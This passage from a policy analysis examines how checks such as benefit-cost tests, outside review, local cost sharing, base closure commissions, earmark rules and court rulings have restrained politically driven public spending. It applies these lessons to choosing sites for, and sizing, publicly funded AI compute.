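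The Army's inspector general agreed with him, according to Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000). Top officials had changed data in the benefit-cost analysis to justify spending $1 billion. The inspector general also saw "strong indications" that a bias towards large construction projects might extend throughout the Corps, and gave its reliance on outside funding as one reason. An agency that depends on construction money has a motive to favor projects in its analysis even when no senator is demanding them.

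The Defense Department had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for an outside opinion. The Council's committee praised the Corps for trying to model the whole region's grain trade, but said the Corps should not use the results because the data and assumptions were flawed. Some forecasts of world grain demand simply extended past trends in a straight line.

The committee also found that the Corps had barely considered cheaper ways to reduce delays. Boats sometimes waited for hours at a lock that stood idle at other times. Better scheduling, congestion fees or tradable permits to use the locks could have shortened the queues almost at once, instead of after ten years of building. Leaving these options out made longer locks look more valuable, because the Corps credited them with ending delays that much cheaper measures could have ended.

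The criticism delayed the project but did not stop it. By March 2006 the Corps wanted $2.3 billion for new locks, repairs to old ones and habitat restoration, according to MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006). John Paul Woodley, the Army's civilian head of the Corps, said the Corps had not justified the expense. Some independent economists expected a return of as little as five cents on the dollar. Congress still authorised new locks in 2007, in the same law that made independent review compulsory for many Corps studies.

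### Did compulsory review change any projects?

The 2007 law required a panel of outside experts to review a study if the project would cost more than $45 million, if the governor of an affected state asked for a review, or if the head of the Corps considered the project controversial. Congress has since raised the cost threshold to $200 million. A contractor picks the panel. The Corps has to respond to the panel's recommendations in writing and send Congress both the recommendations and the response.

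Congress had good reason to want outside review of Army Corps of Engineers studies. In 2006 its auditor, GAO, had examined four of them and concluded that they understated costs and overstated benefits. But GAO's *Peer Review Process for Civil Works Project Studies Can Be Improved* (2012) found that the new reviews made little difference to what the Corps decided to build. The Corps had completed 49 reviews, which cost about $9 million in contracts and fees. In the 17 cases where it had published a final response, it had fully adopted 231 of 274 recommendations. Yet the officials GAO interviewed knew of no study whose outcome had changed.

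This is partly because the panels mostly asked the Corps to explain something better or cover it more fully. They did so in 672 of their 910 recommendations, and identified a problem with the economic analysis in only 34. Timing also mattered, because panels usually saw a study after the Corps had chosen its preferred design. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the reviewers thought that a rejected flood-defence design might work better than the chosen one and asked the Corps to investigate it further, but the Corps declined. On the American River in California, where the review started before the Corps had settled on a design, the panel suggested three changes to the analysis and the Corps had time to make them.

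Staff may also work more carefully when they expect outsiders to check their work, an effect that interviews would miss. Corps headquarters offered another explanation, that its internal reviewers were already catching the same problems. The Upper Mississippi affair makes that explanation hard to accept fully.

An earlier internal body, the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors, was much tougher. Made up of Corps staff, it reviewed thousands of studies between 1902 and 1992 and opposed more than half of them. Some of those proposals may have been so weak that Congress would never have funded them. Still, the contrast suggests that reviewers need the standing to oppose projects at least as much as they need independence. Congress abolished the board amid concerns that it duplicated other reviews.

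The Army may now trim outside review for similar reasons. In February 2026 it ordered a reassessment of all its review requirements, including independent review, to remove outdated or duplicate steps, according to a summary by the consultancy ESA (2026). The same orders moved a different check to the start, giving staff 45 days and less than $100,000 to decide whether a proposed project serves a federal purpose and has at least one version that could justify its cost. If not, the Corps should offer technical help instead of starting a full study.

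### Making the host pay

Local sponsors had long provided land for some projects, but for most types the Water Resources Development Act of 1986 was the first law to require cash from them, according to the National Research Council's *New Directions in Water Resources Planning* (1999).

| Type of project | Local share of construction before 1986 | Local share under the 1986 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour channels | Generally none | 10 to 50 per cent, rising with depth |
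| Flood-control reservoirs | None | 25 to 50 per cent |
| Levees and other local flood defences | Generally land only | 25 to 50 per cent, including land and some cash |
| Inland waterways | None | None, but fuel taxes on barges can cover half |

Supporters of the Act argued that it would subject projects to a market test. If the people who stood to gain would not pay part of the cost, the project was probably not worth building.

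The ten-district example shows why making the host pay part of the cost helps restrain spending. A host that pays half the cost directly also pays a tenth of the other half through national taxes, so each extra dollar of construction costs it 55 cents instead of 10. It stops asking for more when another dollar brings less than 55 cents of benefits. In the notation used earlier, 2 − x/100 = 0.55, so x = 145. The facility costs $145 million and yields about $184.9 million in benefits.

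| Local match | Host's cost per extra dollar | Size the host wants ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cents | 190 | 9.5 |
| 25 per cent | 32.5 cents | 167.5 | 27.2 |
| 50 per cent | 55 cents | 145 | 39.9 |
| Host pays everything | $1 | 100 | 50 |

A 50 per cent match removes half of a project's excess size but three-quarters of the resulting loss, because the last dollars spent on an oversized project are the most wasteful. Even a modest match is therefore worthwhile.

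Legislators responded to the higher price by seeking smaller projects. DelRossi and Inman (1999), in *Changing the Price of Pork*, studied the sizes of the water projects that legislators chose after the Act passed. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the local price reduced the size of project that legislators wanted by about 0.81 per cent for flood control and shoreline protection (an elasticity of −0.81) and by about 2.55 per cent for large navigation projects (−2.55).

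Across the sample, the new rules cut total proposed spending by 35 per cent and proposed federal spending by 48 per cent. Most of the federal saving came from making projects smaller. These figures imply that a $100 million project once paid for entirely by the federal government would shrink to $65 million, with the federal government paying $52 million and the local sponsor $13 million. The reduction in size accounts for $35 million of the $48 million federal saving, and the sponsor's payment accounts for the rest.

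The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact elasticities. In an earlier version of the paper, DelRossi and Inman (1998) put the elasticity for flood control and shoreline projects at −1.3 instead of −0.81. They measured what legislators proposed, which may differ from what the Corps later built. As Knight points out, they did not estimate how large the projects should have been, so their results show that cost sharing made projects smaller, but not that the new sizes were right.

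Cost sharing may also reduce lobbying. *Reducing Rent Seeking by Providing Prizes to the Minority* (Glazer and Proost, 2013) models a legislature that decides how many facilities to fund and an agency that decides who gets them. Members compete for the agency's favour, and a winner has to put in as much effort as the keenest loser would. Suppose there is one facility, and the two members who want it most value it at $10 million and $8 million. The winner puts in $8 million worth of effort. If the host has to contribute $5 million, the facility is worth only $5 million and $3 million to them, and the winner's effort falls to $3 million. This is theory, but it resembles how US agencies choose sites for data centres on federal land.

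### How sponsors and Congress got round the match

James Miller, the White House budget director, told President Reagan that the bill was as good as he could expect, but that Congress had authorised many projects "of dubious economic or environmental" benefit in exchange for cost sharing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *White House Bill File on the 1986 WRDA Bill*.

Some sponsors also paid little more than before, because the land they already had to provide counted towards their share. The National Research Council compared several versions of an $80 million flood project. The sponsor's bill rose from $5 million to $20 million where land cost $5 million, but only from $30 million to $34 million where land cost $30 million. A local government that owns suitable land could likewise cover much of its required share of a data centre's cost, if the rules let it count the land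 at a generous value.

Inland waterways were a bigger gap in cost sharing. Barge fuel taxes could cover half the cost of new work and federal taxpayers would cover the rest, so states owed no match for construction. This category included the Upper Mississippi locks, and the states along that river had little financial reason to settle for better scheduling when they could ask for new locks.

Congress can also pay a sponsor's share through another programme, as it did when it changed the highway law to help Alabama and Mississippi with their costs on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Cost sharing restrains demand only if the region that asks for a project pays its share with its own money.

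### Does matching favour rich regions?

Two regions may need the same levee equally badly, but the richer one can raise its half of the cost more easily, so willingness to pay can be a poor guide to need. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2016), a budget watchdog, made a related complaint that letting sponsors contribute money to more kinds of Corps project would shift funding decisions towards the sponsors and away from a national ranking of priorities.

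The Army's 2026 orders make the problem worse for poor places. Staff must now check a sponsor's finances before a full study begins, and ESA expects this to screen out some sponsors. The check protects the government from projects that nobody can afford to maintain, but a poor town may never learn whether its project would have been worthwhile.

A government can charge poorer regions less, and Congress has waived part of the local share for Guam, American Samoa and other territories. But a lower local share weakens the restraint on project size. In the example above, cutting a district's match from 50 to 25 per cent raises the size it wants from 145 to 167.5. Exceptions also give legislators something new to lobby for, so a published formula based on income would be safer than case-by-case waivers. The European Union's matching rules for AI compute have the same problem.

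### Which check has the best evidence?

Cost sharing has the strongest evidence, because DelRossi and Inman could observe how the same kind of request changed when a law changed its price. But the evidence depends heavily on their work, since in 2003 Knight knew of no other study that had tested the effect on individual legislators. Benefit-cost tests come second. Hird found that they improved the Corps's choices, but the agency's officials could alter the figures. Outside review comes last, because GAO found no project that the compulsory reviews had changed. However, its audit covered only the first four years of reviews, and most of those reviews came too late to affect the projects.

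Governments would need to set a match for AI compute carefully, because much of the benefit may fall outside the host district. Suppose that for each dollar spent, a public machine returns 30 cents to its host and $1.20 to the rest of the country. Under a 50 per cent match, a host that is one of ten equal districts would pay 55 cents per dollar, made up of its 50-cent match and a tenth of the remaining 50 cents. It would refuse the machine, even though the total return is $1.50 per dollar. It would accept only a match below about 22 per cent. To set the right match, a government would need a fair estimate of who benefits, so it would face the forecasting problem again.

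These checks would be even harder to apply to leased federal land. The Corps's rules apply to water projects, so a government would have to write new ones for data centres. When it leases land to a private developer, it may have no construction budget to which it could apply an economic test or cost sharing.

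## Did changing who decides restrain spending?

Economic tests and cost sharing change the information or the price that decision-makers face, but leave the decision with the same people. Congress and several presidents have also tried giving the decision to others, such as an independent commission or civil servants using a scoring system, and courts have sometimes taken the decision away.

### Carter's list of water projects

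The evidence that presidents steer grants towards contested states suggests that most of them don't try very hard to stop wasteful local projects, even though they have a veto over spending bills and answer to voters nationwide. Jimmy Carter was an exception, and began trying to stop such projects within five weeks of taking office.

On 21 February 1977, Carter (1977) sent Congress a list of dams and other water projects that he wanted to drop from the budget. He estimated that this would save $289 million in the first year and up to $5.1 billion in total. Ernest Graves, a general who ran the Corps's civil works, recalled an earlier, longer list of 51 projects. It was never released because Vice-President Walter Mondale wanted to limit the political damage.

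After a review, Carter's April statement, *Water Resource Projects* (Carter 1977), recommended cancelling 18 projects, changing five and continuing nine. The House Appropriations Committee restored funding for nearly all the projects he had opposed. In June, Silvio Conte of Massachusetts and Butler Derrick, who opposed the dam in his own South Carolina district, tried to cut 16 projects and shrink another. They lost 218 to 194, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Water Projects* (1977).

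That was a much better result than in 1998, when only 79 members voted to remove the highway projects. Carter's support probably helped, but so did the short list, since cutting 17 projects threatened only a few members. Removing the 1,653 highway projects would have threatened almost everybody.

Carter then accepted a compromise. When he signed the bill in August, he said that nine projects had been deleted and four modified, and called this "unprecedented progress" (*Public Works Appropriations Bill*, Carter 1977). The nine deletions were half the cancellations he had asked for in April. In his memoirs he said he regretted signing, because people had rightly taken it as a sign of weakness.

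Congress continued to resist Carter. The next year it put six contested projects into the spending bill after he had warned that he would veto it, High Country News reported. The bill also funded 53 new construction starts and abolished the Water Resources Council, which Carter was using to reform how agencies evaluated projects, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

This time Carter vetoed the bill. In *Remarks on Vetoing H.R. 12928*, Carter (1978) said that the decision had not been easy, but that he had to control inflation and unnecessary spending. The House vote to override was 223 to 190, 53 votes short of the two-thirds required (League of Conservation Voters' *Water Projects III* (1978)). Carter had slightly fewer supporters than in 1977, but he won because a president needs only about a third of the votes in one chamber to sustain a veto.

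A veto rejects a whole bill, including the parts the president wants, and he may have to repeat the veto every year. In 1996 Congress passed a law letting presidents cancel single items. Bill Clinton cancelled 82 the following year, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1998.

Graves thought that all but a few of the projects on Carter's public list went ahead. He was a Corps officer and no admirer of Carter's approach, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a project-by-project count. The political damage to Carter is also hard to measure. *Water projects*, an opinion column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, says that he was beaten and lost support. It quotes the sociologist Wendy Espeland, who wrote that water projects had long been the main material for logrolling in Congress. If so, attacking them would have lost him votes on bills unrelated to water.

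### The base closure commissions

Closing a military base presents the problem of shared costs in reverse. Suppose each of the ten districts in the earlier example has a surplus base, which costs taxpayers $100 million a year and is worth $60 million to the district around it. If all ten close, every district loses $60 million and saves $100 million in taxes, so they all gain. But a district that gives up its base alone loses $60 million and saves only $10 million. Each representative therefore defends the local base, even if they all agree that the country has too many.

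In 1977 Congress made closures harder by requiring advance notice and environmental studies, and the Defense Department closed no major base for the next decade. In 1988 Congress tried a commission instead, and it did so again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005 under a 1990 law with tighter rules. Under that law, the department proposed a list using published criteria that gave priority to military value. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president had to accept or return the list as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

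This procedure worked mainly because members could not trade votes to take individual bases off the list, and because they had to act to stop the closures, whereas before they only had to delay. The president could also veto a resolution to stop the closures. Members voted for the procedure before they knew whose bases would close, much as the legislators in Weingast's model choose a rule before they know who will be in the majority.

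The first four rounds closed 97 major bases. GAO estimated that they had saved about $29 billion, after costs, by 2003 and would save about $7 billion each year afterward. Members from the affected places forced votes, but the House rejected the resolution against the 1988 list by 381 to 43 and the one against the 2005 list by 324 to 85.

It is harder to tell whether politics influenced the lists themselves. A fair test would compare bases of similar military value in districts with and without powerful representatives. In 2005 the commission accepted 119 of the department's 190 recommendations unchanged. It rejected proposals to close Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, the submarine base at New London in Connecticut and the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine, all after determined local campaigns. The commission gave military and financial reasons, and it may have been right. Hearings are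 meant to let local people point out mistakes, so a justified correction looks much like successful lobbying.

The clearest political interference came from President Clinton. In 1995 the commission voted to close two large Air Force maintenance depots, in Sacramento and San Antonio. Clinton accepted the list but promised to keep much of the work at the sites by giving it to private contractors. He faced re-election the next year, and California had 54 electoral votes. Republicans in Congress said he had broken the bargain, and they did not approve another round of closures until 2001. The political scientist Kenneth Mayer had earlier credited the commissions with solving Congress's problem, but he titled his later account of the affair *The Limits of Delegation*.

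The 2005 round also shows that an independent commission can rely on bad forecasts. GAO found that the cost of carrying out the round rose from $21 billion to about $35 billion, while the expected saving over 20 years fell from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. The commissions worked only when Congress agreed in advance to give up control, and during the 2010s it repeatedly refused the Defense Department's requests for another round. This left the military with spare land, some of which it now offers for data centres.

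### The Tellico Dam

Congress created another expert panel in 1978 but kept the power to overrule it. The Tennessee Valley Authority had almost finished a dam at Tellico, on the Little Tennessee River, when a biologist found a small endangered fish, the snail darter, living upstream. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Endangered Species Act barred the authority from finishing the dam, however much it had already spent.

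Congress responded by setting up a committee that could exempt a project from the Act if its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. The seven members included three cabinet-level secretaries and the president's chief economist, and an exemption needed five votes. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico.

Their reasons were economic. Finishing the dam would have cost roughly $700,000 a year more than it was worth, partly because the reservoir would flood valuable farmland. This was true even though the dam was about 95 per cent complete and the money already spent gave it a large advantage, as it had the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Charles Schultze, the economist on the committee, implied that the original design was poor.

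The dam's supporters then went back to Congress. In June 1979 John Duncan, a representative from Tennessee, offered an amendment to the annual energy and water spending bill to exempt Tellico from the Act and every other law that could block it. The House accepted the amendment in less than a minute, without debate, and the Senate kept it by 48 votes to 44. Carter had fought such projects for two years, but he signed the bill, and the authority closed the dam's gates that November.

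Tellico had failed a more demanding test than most of the water projects in this history faced, in front of senior officials and with national newspaper coverage. The difference from the base closures was procedural. Defenders of a base had to assemble a majority against the entire list, while Duncan needed only to get one paragraph into a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

### From earmarks to letters

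Congress has also restricted its own members, requiring them in 2007 to put their names to their earmarks and certify that they had no financial interest in them. By the White House's count, earmarks fell from about $19 billion in 2005 to about $11 billion in 2010. Disclosure can't explain the whole drop, since both parties were also promising to cut earmarks. Naming sponsors may not deter politicians who want voters to credit them for local projects.

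Party leaders banned all earmarks starting in 2011, but legislators could still write to or phone an agency and ask it to fund a project from its general budget. These practices became known as lettermarking and phonemarking. The New York Times reported in December 2010 that Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican who opposed earmarks, had written to the Department of Education to request money for a local school district.

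President George W. Bush had tried to stop this practice in 2008 by ordering agencies not to fund projects because of such requests unless the projects merited the money. Agencies were also supposed to publish the letters. But agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, so an official has reason to listen to a member of the appropriations committee whether or not the letter is public.

Kirk wrote his letter before the ban, so it shows only that the route was already open. To show that the ban led more members to use it, researchers would need to compare contacts before and after 2011, which is hard because telephone calls leave few records. The ban certainly made decisions by agencies and presidents more important.

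Earmarks returned in 2021 with new limits. Members must post their requests online, for-profit companies can't receive the money, and the total can't exceed 1 per cent of discretionary spending. The total still rose from $9.1 billion for 4,963 projects in 2022 to $15.3 billion for 7,234 projects in 2023. The rules let a member earmark money for a university supercomputer, as Ted Stevens once did for Alaska, but not for a company's data centre, so a member who wanted to help a company would have to lobby a department.

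### Scored competitions

One way to limit favoritism by agencies is to make applicants compete and have staff score their projects. In the TIGER transport grant program, later renamed BUILD and RAISE, staff rate each project against published criteria, senior officials review the ratings, and the Secretary of Transportation makes the final choice.

In the first round, more than 1,400 applicants competed for $1.5 billion. About half of the winners came from the second-best category, "recommended", ahead of many projects that staff had "highly recommended". GAO examined the round in 2011 and said that the department had not properly recorded why it passed over the stronger applications. The department may have had an innocent reason, because the law required it to spread grants fairly across the country and limited how much any one state could receive. But a secretary can use the same requirement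 to justify almost any individual choice.

The 2013 round was worse. GAO found in 2014 that the department had advanced lower-rated projects over higher-rated ones, raised the ratings of some projects it had already selected, and accepted applications after the deadline. It did not clearly document its reasons for any of these decisions. Raising ratings after selection is the most troubling of these, because anyone who later compared ratings with awards would find that they matched.

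The scores did not prevent any of this, but they allowed GAO to find it. When a legislator asks for a bridge in a private meeting, there is no list of rejected projects to compare it with. A scored competition would restrain a secretary more if the law let the department choose only from the top category. An outside committee in effect imposed this limit when it drew up a short list of sites for the Superconducting Super Collider.

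### The grants cancelled in October 2025

Favouritism can also influence who loses money. On 1 October 2025, the first day of a government shutdown, White House budget director Russell Vought announced that the administration was cancelling nearly $8 billion of energy funding in 16 states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The Energy Department said that the projects were uneconomic or did too little for the country's energy needs, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the cuts "business decisions" (Daly, 2026, *Trump administration admits it canceled $7.6 billion in clean energy projects*).

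The department's own review provides a baseline for judging favouritism. According to FactCheck.org's *Wright’s Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States*, the department reviewed about 2,300 grants and marked 624 for termination, in both Republican- and Democratic-voting states. It sent the list to Vought's office, which chose the ones to include in the announcement. Of the 284 recipients who then got notices, 283 were in states that had voted for Harris and one was in Canada. The other 340 were all in states that had voted for Donald Trump, and none of them had lost their grants by mid-May 2026.

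The city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, and five other organisations sued. In January 2026 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and restored their seven grants, worth $27.6 million. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) applied the weakest test in constitutional law, which requires only a rational link between the distinction the government draws and a legitimate purpose. The government's stated purpose was to align grants with the administration's energy priorities, but the department had cancelled awards in California and Illinois for monitoring methane in Appalachia while keeping practically identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. Its lawyers admitted that location was a primary reason for the choice and could not explain how a state's vote affected the value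 of a project.

The government also argued that politics is a routine part of federal spending, and compared the cancellations to pork-barrel projects. Mehta disagreed, writing that a project that helps one district can still serve a public purpose. He cited a case in which a court upheld a legal exemption for a single Seattle bus company because the exemption reduced traffic on baseball days. He also accepted the plaintiffs' point that winning extra money for a district is different from taking away money that the government has already awarded. At a December hearing, a government lawyer had claimed that the president could cancel every discretionary grant in states that voted against him, according to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*.

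Eighteen days after Mehta's ruling, Judge Rita Lin in California reached a different result on the same cancellations. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), she refused to restore University of California researchers' grants while their case continued, despite evidence that 98 per cent of the cancelled awards were in Democratic-voting states. That pattern did not persuade her without evidence of how officials had chosen which awards to cancel. She reasoned that projects in Republican-voting states might simply have fitted the department's new priorities better, and nobody had yet ruled that out. Fu makes much the same objection to studies of presidential favouritism.

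That evidence came in a filing that became public in July 2026, in which the department agreed that it had chosen the grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". It admitted this to avoid handing over documents and answering questions under oath, so we still know little about who in the White House made the selection. Wright continued to deny that politics had affected the department's decisions. He distinguished the original reviews from the choice of which cancellations to announce, which he said others had made. William Funk, a former Energy Department lawyer, told FactCheck.org that only the department had the legal power to end the grants.

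Wright said in April that the department would appeal the Saint Paul ruling once it was final, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy Department Will Continue Fight Over Grant Funding Cuts* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* listed no appeal by 22 July, though the government normally has 60 days to file one. In June, Mehta restored another 11 grants worth $82.1 million after the government agreed to the same facts as before (ExchangeMonitor's *Federal judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of several clean energy grants* (2026)).

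In the California case, the government asked Lin in August to rule in its favour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment and Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026) argues, among other things, that researchers can't sue because the grants belong to their universities, and that disputes over cancelled grants should go to a different court, which hears contract claims. Lin scheduled a hearing for 20 October. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court refused to hear the administration's appeal against orders restoring roughly $1 billion in University of California research grants. The refusal did not settle the claim about Democratic-voting states, because Lin had declined to issue such an order against the Energy Department.

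Mehta's two rulings together restored about $110 million, or 1.5 per cent of the money the department said it had cancelled. Each group of recipients had to sue for its own grants. Mehta also refused to forbid similar cancellations in future, because the plaintiffs had their money back and could not show an imminent threat.

An agency can avoid such a ruling by giving a plausible reason and keeping to it. Mehta stressed that political considerations are not unlawful in themselves and that the case was unusual because the government had admitted so much. An agency can also delay funding rather than cancel it, which gives a judge less to strike down. *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants that would fix the grid* (St. John, 2026) reports that the department has both stalled and cancelled funding for electricity projects, in Republican and Democratic states. Plaintiffs who win in court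 may still not get the money. In August a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze of grants from two Biden-era laws but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026).

### Which checks held?

The base closure commissions restrained Congress most effectively, and they also limited presidents, who could not remove individual bases from the list. Carter's veto also held, but only for one bill. The Tellico committee delayed Congress by less than a year. The earmark ban stopped members from writing projects into spending bills, but it gave agencies and the White House more discretion over the same kinds of project.

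Much less has restrained the executive. Judge Mehta's rulings restrained it in the case of 18 grants, after the government had conceded the main facts. Scored competitions left the final choice with a secretary, but made that choice easier for auditors to criticise afterwards.

None of these cases involved a data centre, so any lesson for AI compute is an inference. The rules that worked best were mostly designed to control legislators, and a stricter earmark rule would not affect leases of federal land. Under a closer equivalent of the base closure law, an outside panel would rank the available sites by published criteria, and the energy secretary could choose only from the top few. Congress could pass such a law most easily before anyone knew which states had the best sites. But the Energy Department has already named its 16 candidates and chosen four, so legislators from those states know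 what they stand to lose.

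## Where would AI compute go, and how large would it be, if need decided?

A panel ranking sites for AI compute would first have to agree on what makes a site good. A researcher trying to detect patronage in the choice of sites needs the same standard for comparison. Engineers and economists have identified most of the criteria, but they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

### Choosing a site

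Power is the first consideration, mainly because it takes so long to get. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can usually finish a large data centre in one to two years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight. In Northern Virginia, which has about 13 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, new projects wait five to seven years for a connection. Large projects face particular delays, with requests for 200 MW or more taking over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

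Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Taking both routes into account, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. It is therefore usually better to build where spare power is already available than to wait for cheaper power at another site.

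The same data centre also strains some grids much more than others. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the electricity that data centres may need in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. The ratio was close to 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon, but below 0.1 in Texas and Japan. The paper uses language models to infer where companies would build, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a region with many data centres may be a poor place for the next one.

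Water can rule out a site that has enough power. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), air can't cool racks of chips that draw more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts each, so operators switch to liquid cooling and may then need a water permit. Fibre is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that laying it costs about $53,000 per kilometre, so a 200-kilometre link would cost around $11 million, a small part of a multibillion-dollar project.

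Security risks can change the ranking. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). An attack that disables cooling equipment or transformers can stop a whole cluster even if it misses the chips. Yet Qu and colleagues' model, which combines power, water, fibre, land and financing risk, ranks the Arabian Peninsula among the best places to build, along with Canada and the Nordic countries. The model accounts for war only through its effect on the cost of finance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged conflict would move the Emirates from first to sixth of the ten countries they studied.

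Skilled workers matter mostly during construction, when a shortage of electricians or grid engineers can delay the project. Local opposition can also rule out a site that meets every technical requirement.

A government could weigh these factors before any developer applies. Kim, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center*, propose a method in which planners first reject places where a large new load would make the grid unreliable. They then estimate how a data centre at each remaining place would affect the wider electricity market, and score and rank the places. In a test on an artificial version of the Texas grid, the range of workable sites for a 1 GW data centre grew by 9 to 17 per cent if the operator agreed to pause or move some of its work when the grid was under strain.

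Their scoring formula gives the most weight to the criteria that vary most among the sites. This makes it harder for a planner to adjust the weights to help a favoured place. But the criterion that varies most isn't always the most important, so a government might do better to choose the weights itself and publish them before it sees the applications.

### Which work can run far from users?

Nobody using an AI model is waiting for a reply while the developer trains it, so training can take place wherever there is enough power. Inference is more complicated. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, break the delay that a user experiences into four parts:

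total delay = user to local server + (exchanges × round trip to the distant computer) + queue + computing time

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a computer 4,000 kilometres away adds 40 milliseconds per round trip. Somebody asking a single question would hardly notice. But if a task needs 50 exchanges between a local server and the distant computer, the distance adds two seconds. That would be too slow for a spoken conversation or for controlling a robot, but it wouldn't matter to a company analysing documents overnight.

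Distance isn't always the main cause of delay, either. *WANSpec* (2026) measured response times in different regions of Amazon's cloud and found that queues in busy regions could be so long that a data centre on another continent would respond faster.

Luo and Yang point to two other limits. Moving a long conversation to another site may mean processing much of it again, and the law may require some data to stay in a particular country. For public compute, the law probably matters more than speed, since a government won't want its health or military records abroad. That is a reason to build within the country, but rarely a reason to choose one district over another. Politicians therefore have a weak case when they say every region needs its own machine to serve local users.

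### How large should the machine be?

An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, because buying a chip costs far more than running it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports in the last part of its series *Compute in America* (2025) that building a data centre cost about $45,000 for each H100 chip. Over a useful life of four years, that comes to $11,250 a year, compared with about $550 for electricity.

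Suppose an agency spends $450 million on a machine with 10,000 of these chips, but its researchers need only 6,000. The other 4,000 cost $45 million a year, or $180 million over their lives. Switching them off saves just $2.2 million a year in electricity. The table shows how the cost of each chip in use rises as more of the machine is idle.

| Share of chips in use | Yearly cost for each chip in use |
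|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $13,050 |
| 70 per cent | $16,600 |
| 50 per cent | $23,050 |
| 30 per cent | $38,050 |

Some idle capacity is normal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 70 per cent utilisation for a commercial data centre. A machine that was always full would make researchers wait.

The right size depends on how likely each extra chip is to be used. Suppose a chip costs about $11,200 a year, and a year's work on it is worth $20,000 after paying for electricity. The agency should keep adding chips as long as the next one has at least a 56 per cent chance of being needed. A region that paid only a tenth of the cost but had the machine to itself would want to keep adding chips until that chance fell to about 6 per cent. This is another example of the law of 1/n, in which the excess is idle chips.

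An agency can also avoid guessing by buying chips in stages. Hardware makes up $30 billion of Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate for a gigawatt, or $7.5 billion a year over four years. The other $14 billion comes to about $0.9 billion a year if everything it buys lasts 15 years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for buildings, power and cooling. Keeping an empty building with a power connection therefore costs about an eighth as much as keeping the same capacity in idle chips.

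So it can make sense to secure more space and power than a project needs at first, provided no other users are waiting for the same power. Filling the building with chips before there is work for them is much harder to justify, though some local governments in China have done it.

### What would safety require?

The purpose of a public machine should determine its size. Independent testers need to run a finished model many times, but they don't have to train one. Safety researchers may also need to train or retrain models to learn what causes bad behaviour. IFP cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 MW. A public machine of that size could support a lot of testing and many smaller training experiments. A government that wants a gigawatt for safety research should have to explain why it needs so much more power.

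Safety is also a reason to have fewer sites. A developer's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Outside testers who hold a copy need to protect it as carefully as the developer does, and every extra site with a copy is another place to guard. If legislators insisted on a secure testing centre in every region, they would make theft easier.

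IFP argues that companies won't protect their models' weights well enough on their own. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't, while the whole country suffers if a hostile government steals a powerful model. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants for clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, companies would have to defend their data centres against the most sophisticated attackers, including state-backed hackers. Intelligence agencies would help by testing the defences and screening staff.

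The zones would go where companies could build quickly, such as federal land and the sites of nuclear plants or retiring coal plants. When IFP wrote, 5 GW was about 50 times the size of the largest AI cluster, and it is now roughly five times the size of the largest, at New Carlisle.

The exchange is attractive because speed is worth a lot to developers. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, opening a 5 GW zone a year earlier would be worth about $27 billion. That value also weakens the case for adding public finance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support fast permits for projects that meet public conditions, but they oppose spending scarce public money on such a profitable industry.

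Enforcement would be difficult because the company gets its permit at the start but has to maintain its security for years. Once the company has spent tens of billions of dollars on the site, officials may be as reluctant to shut it down as the judge was to stop the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. If officials approved the site in phases, with a security test before each one, their threat to stop the project would be more believable.

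IFP also suggests restricting public access to environmental reviews of classified projects, partly because this would make it harder for opponents to sue. It is reasonable to keep the layout of a data centre's defences secret, but if the government also hides its reasons for choosing the site, outsiders can't tell whether it chose on merit.

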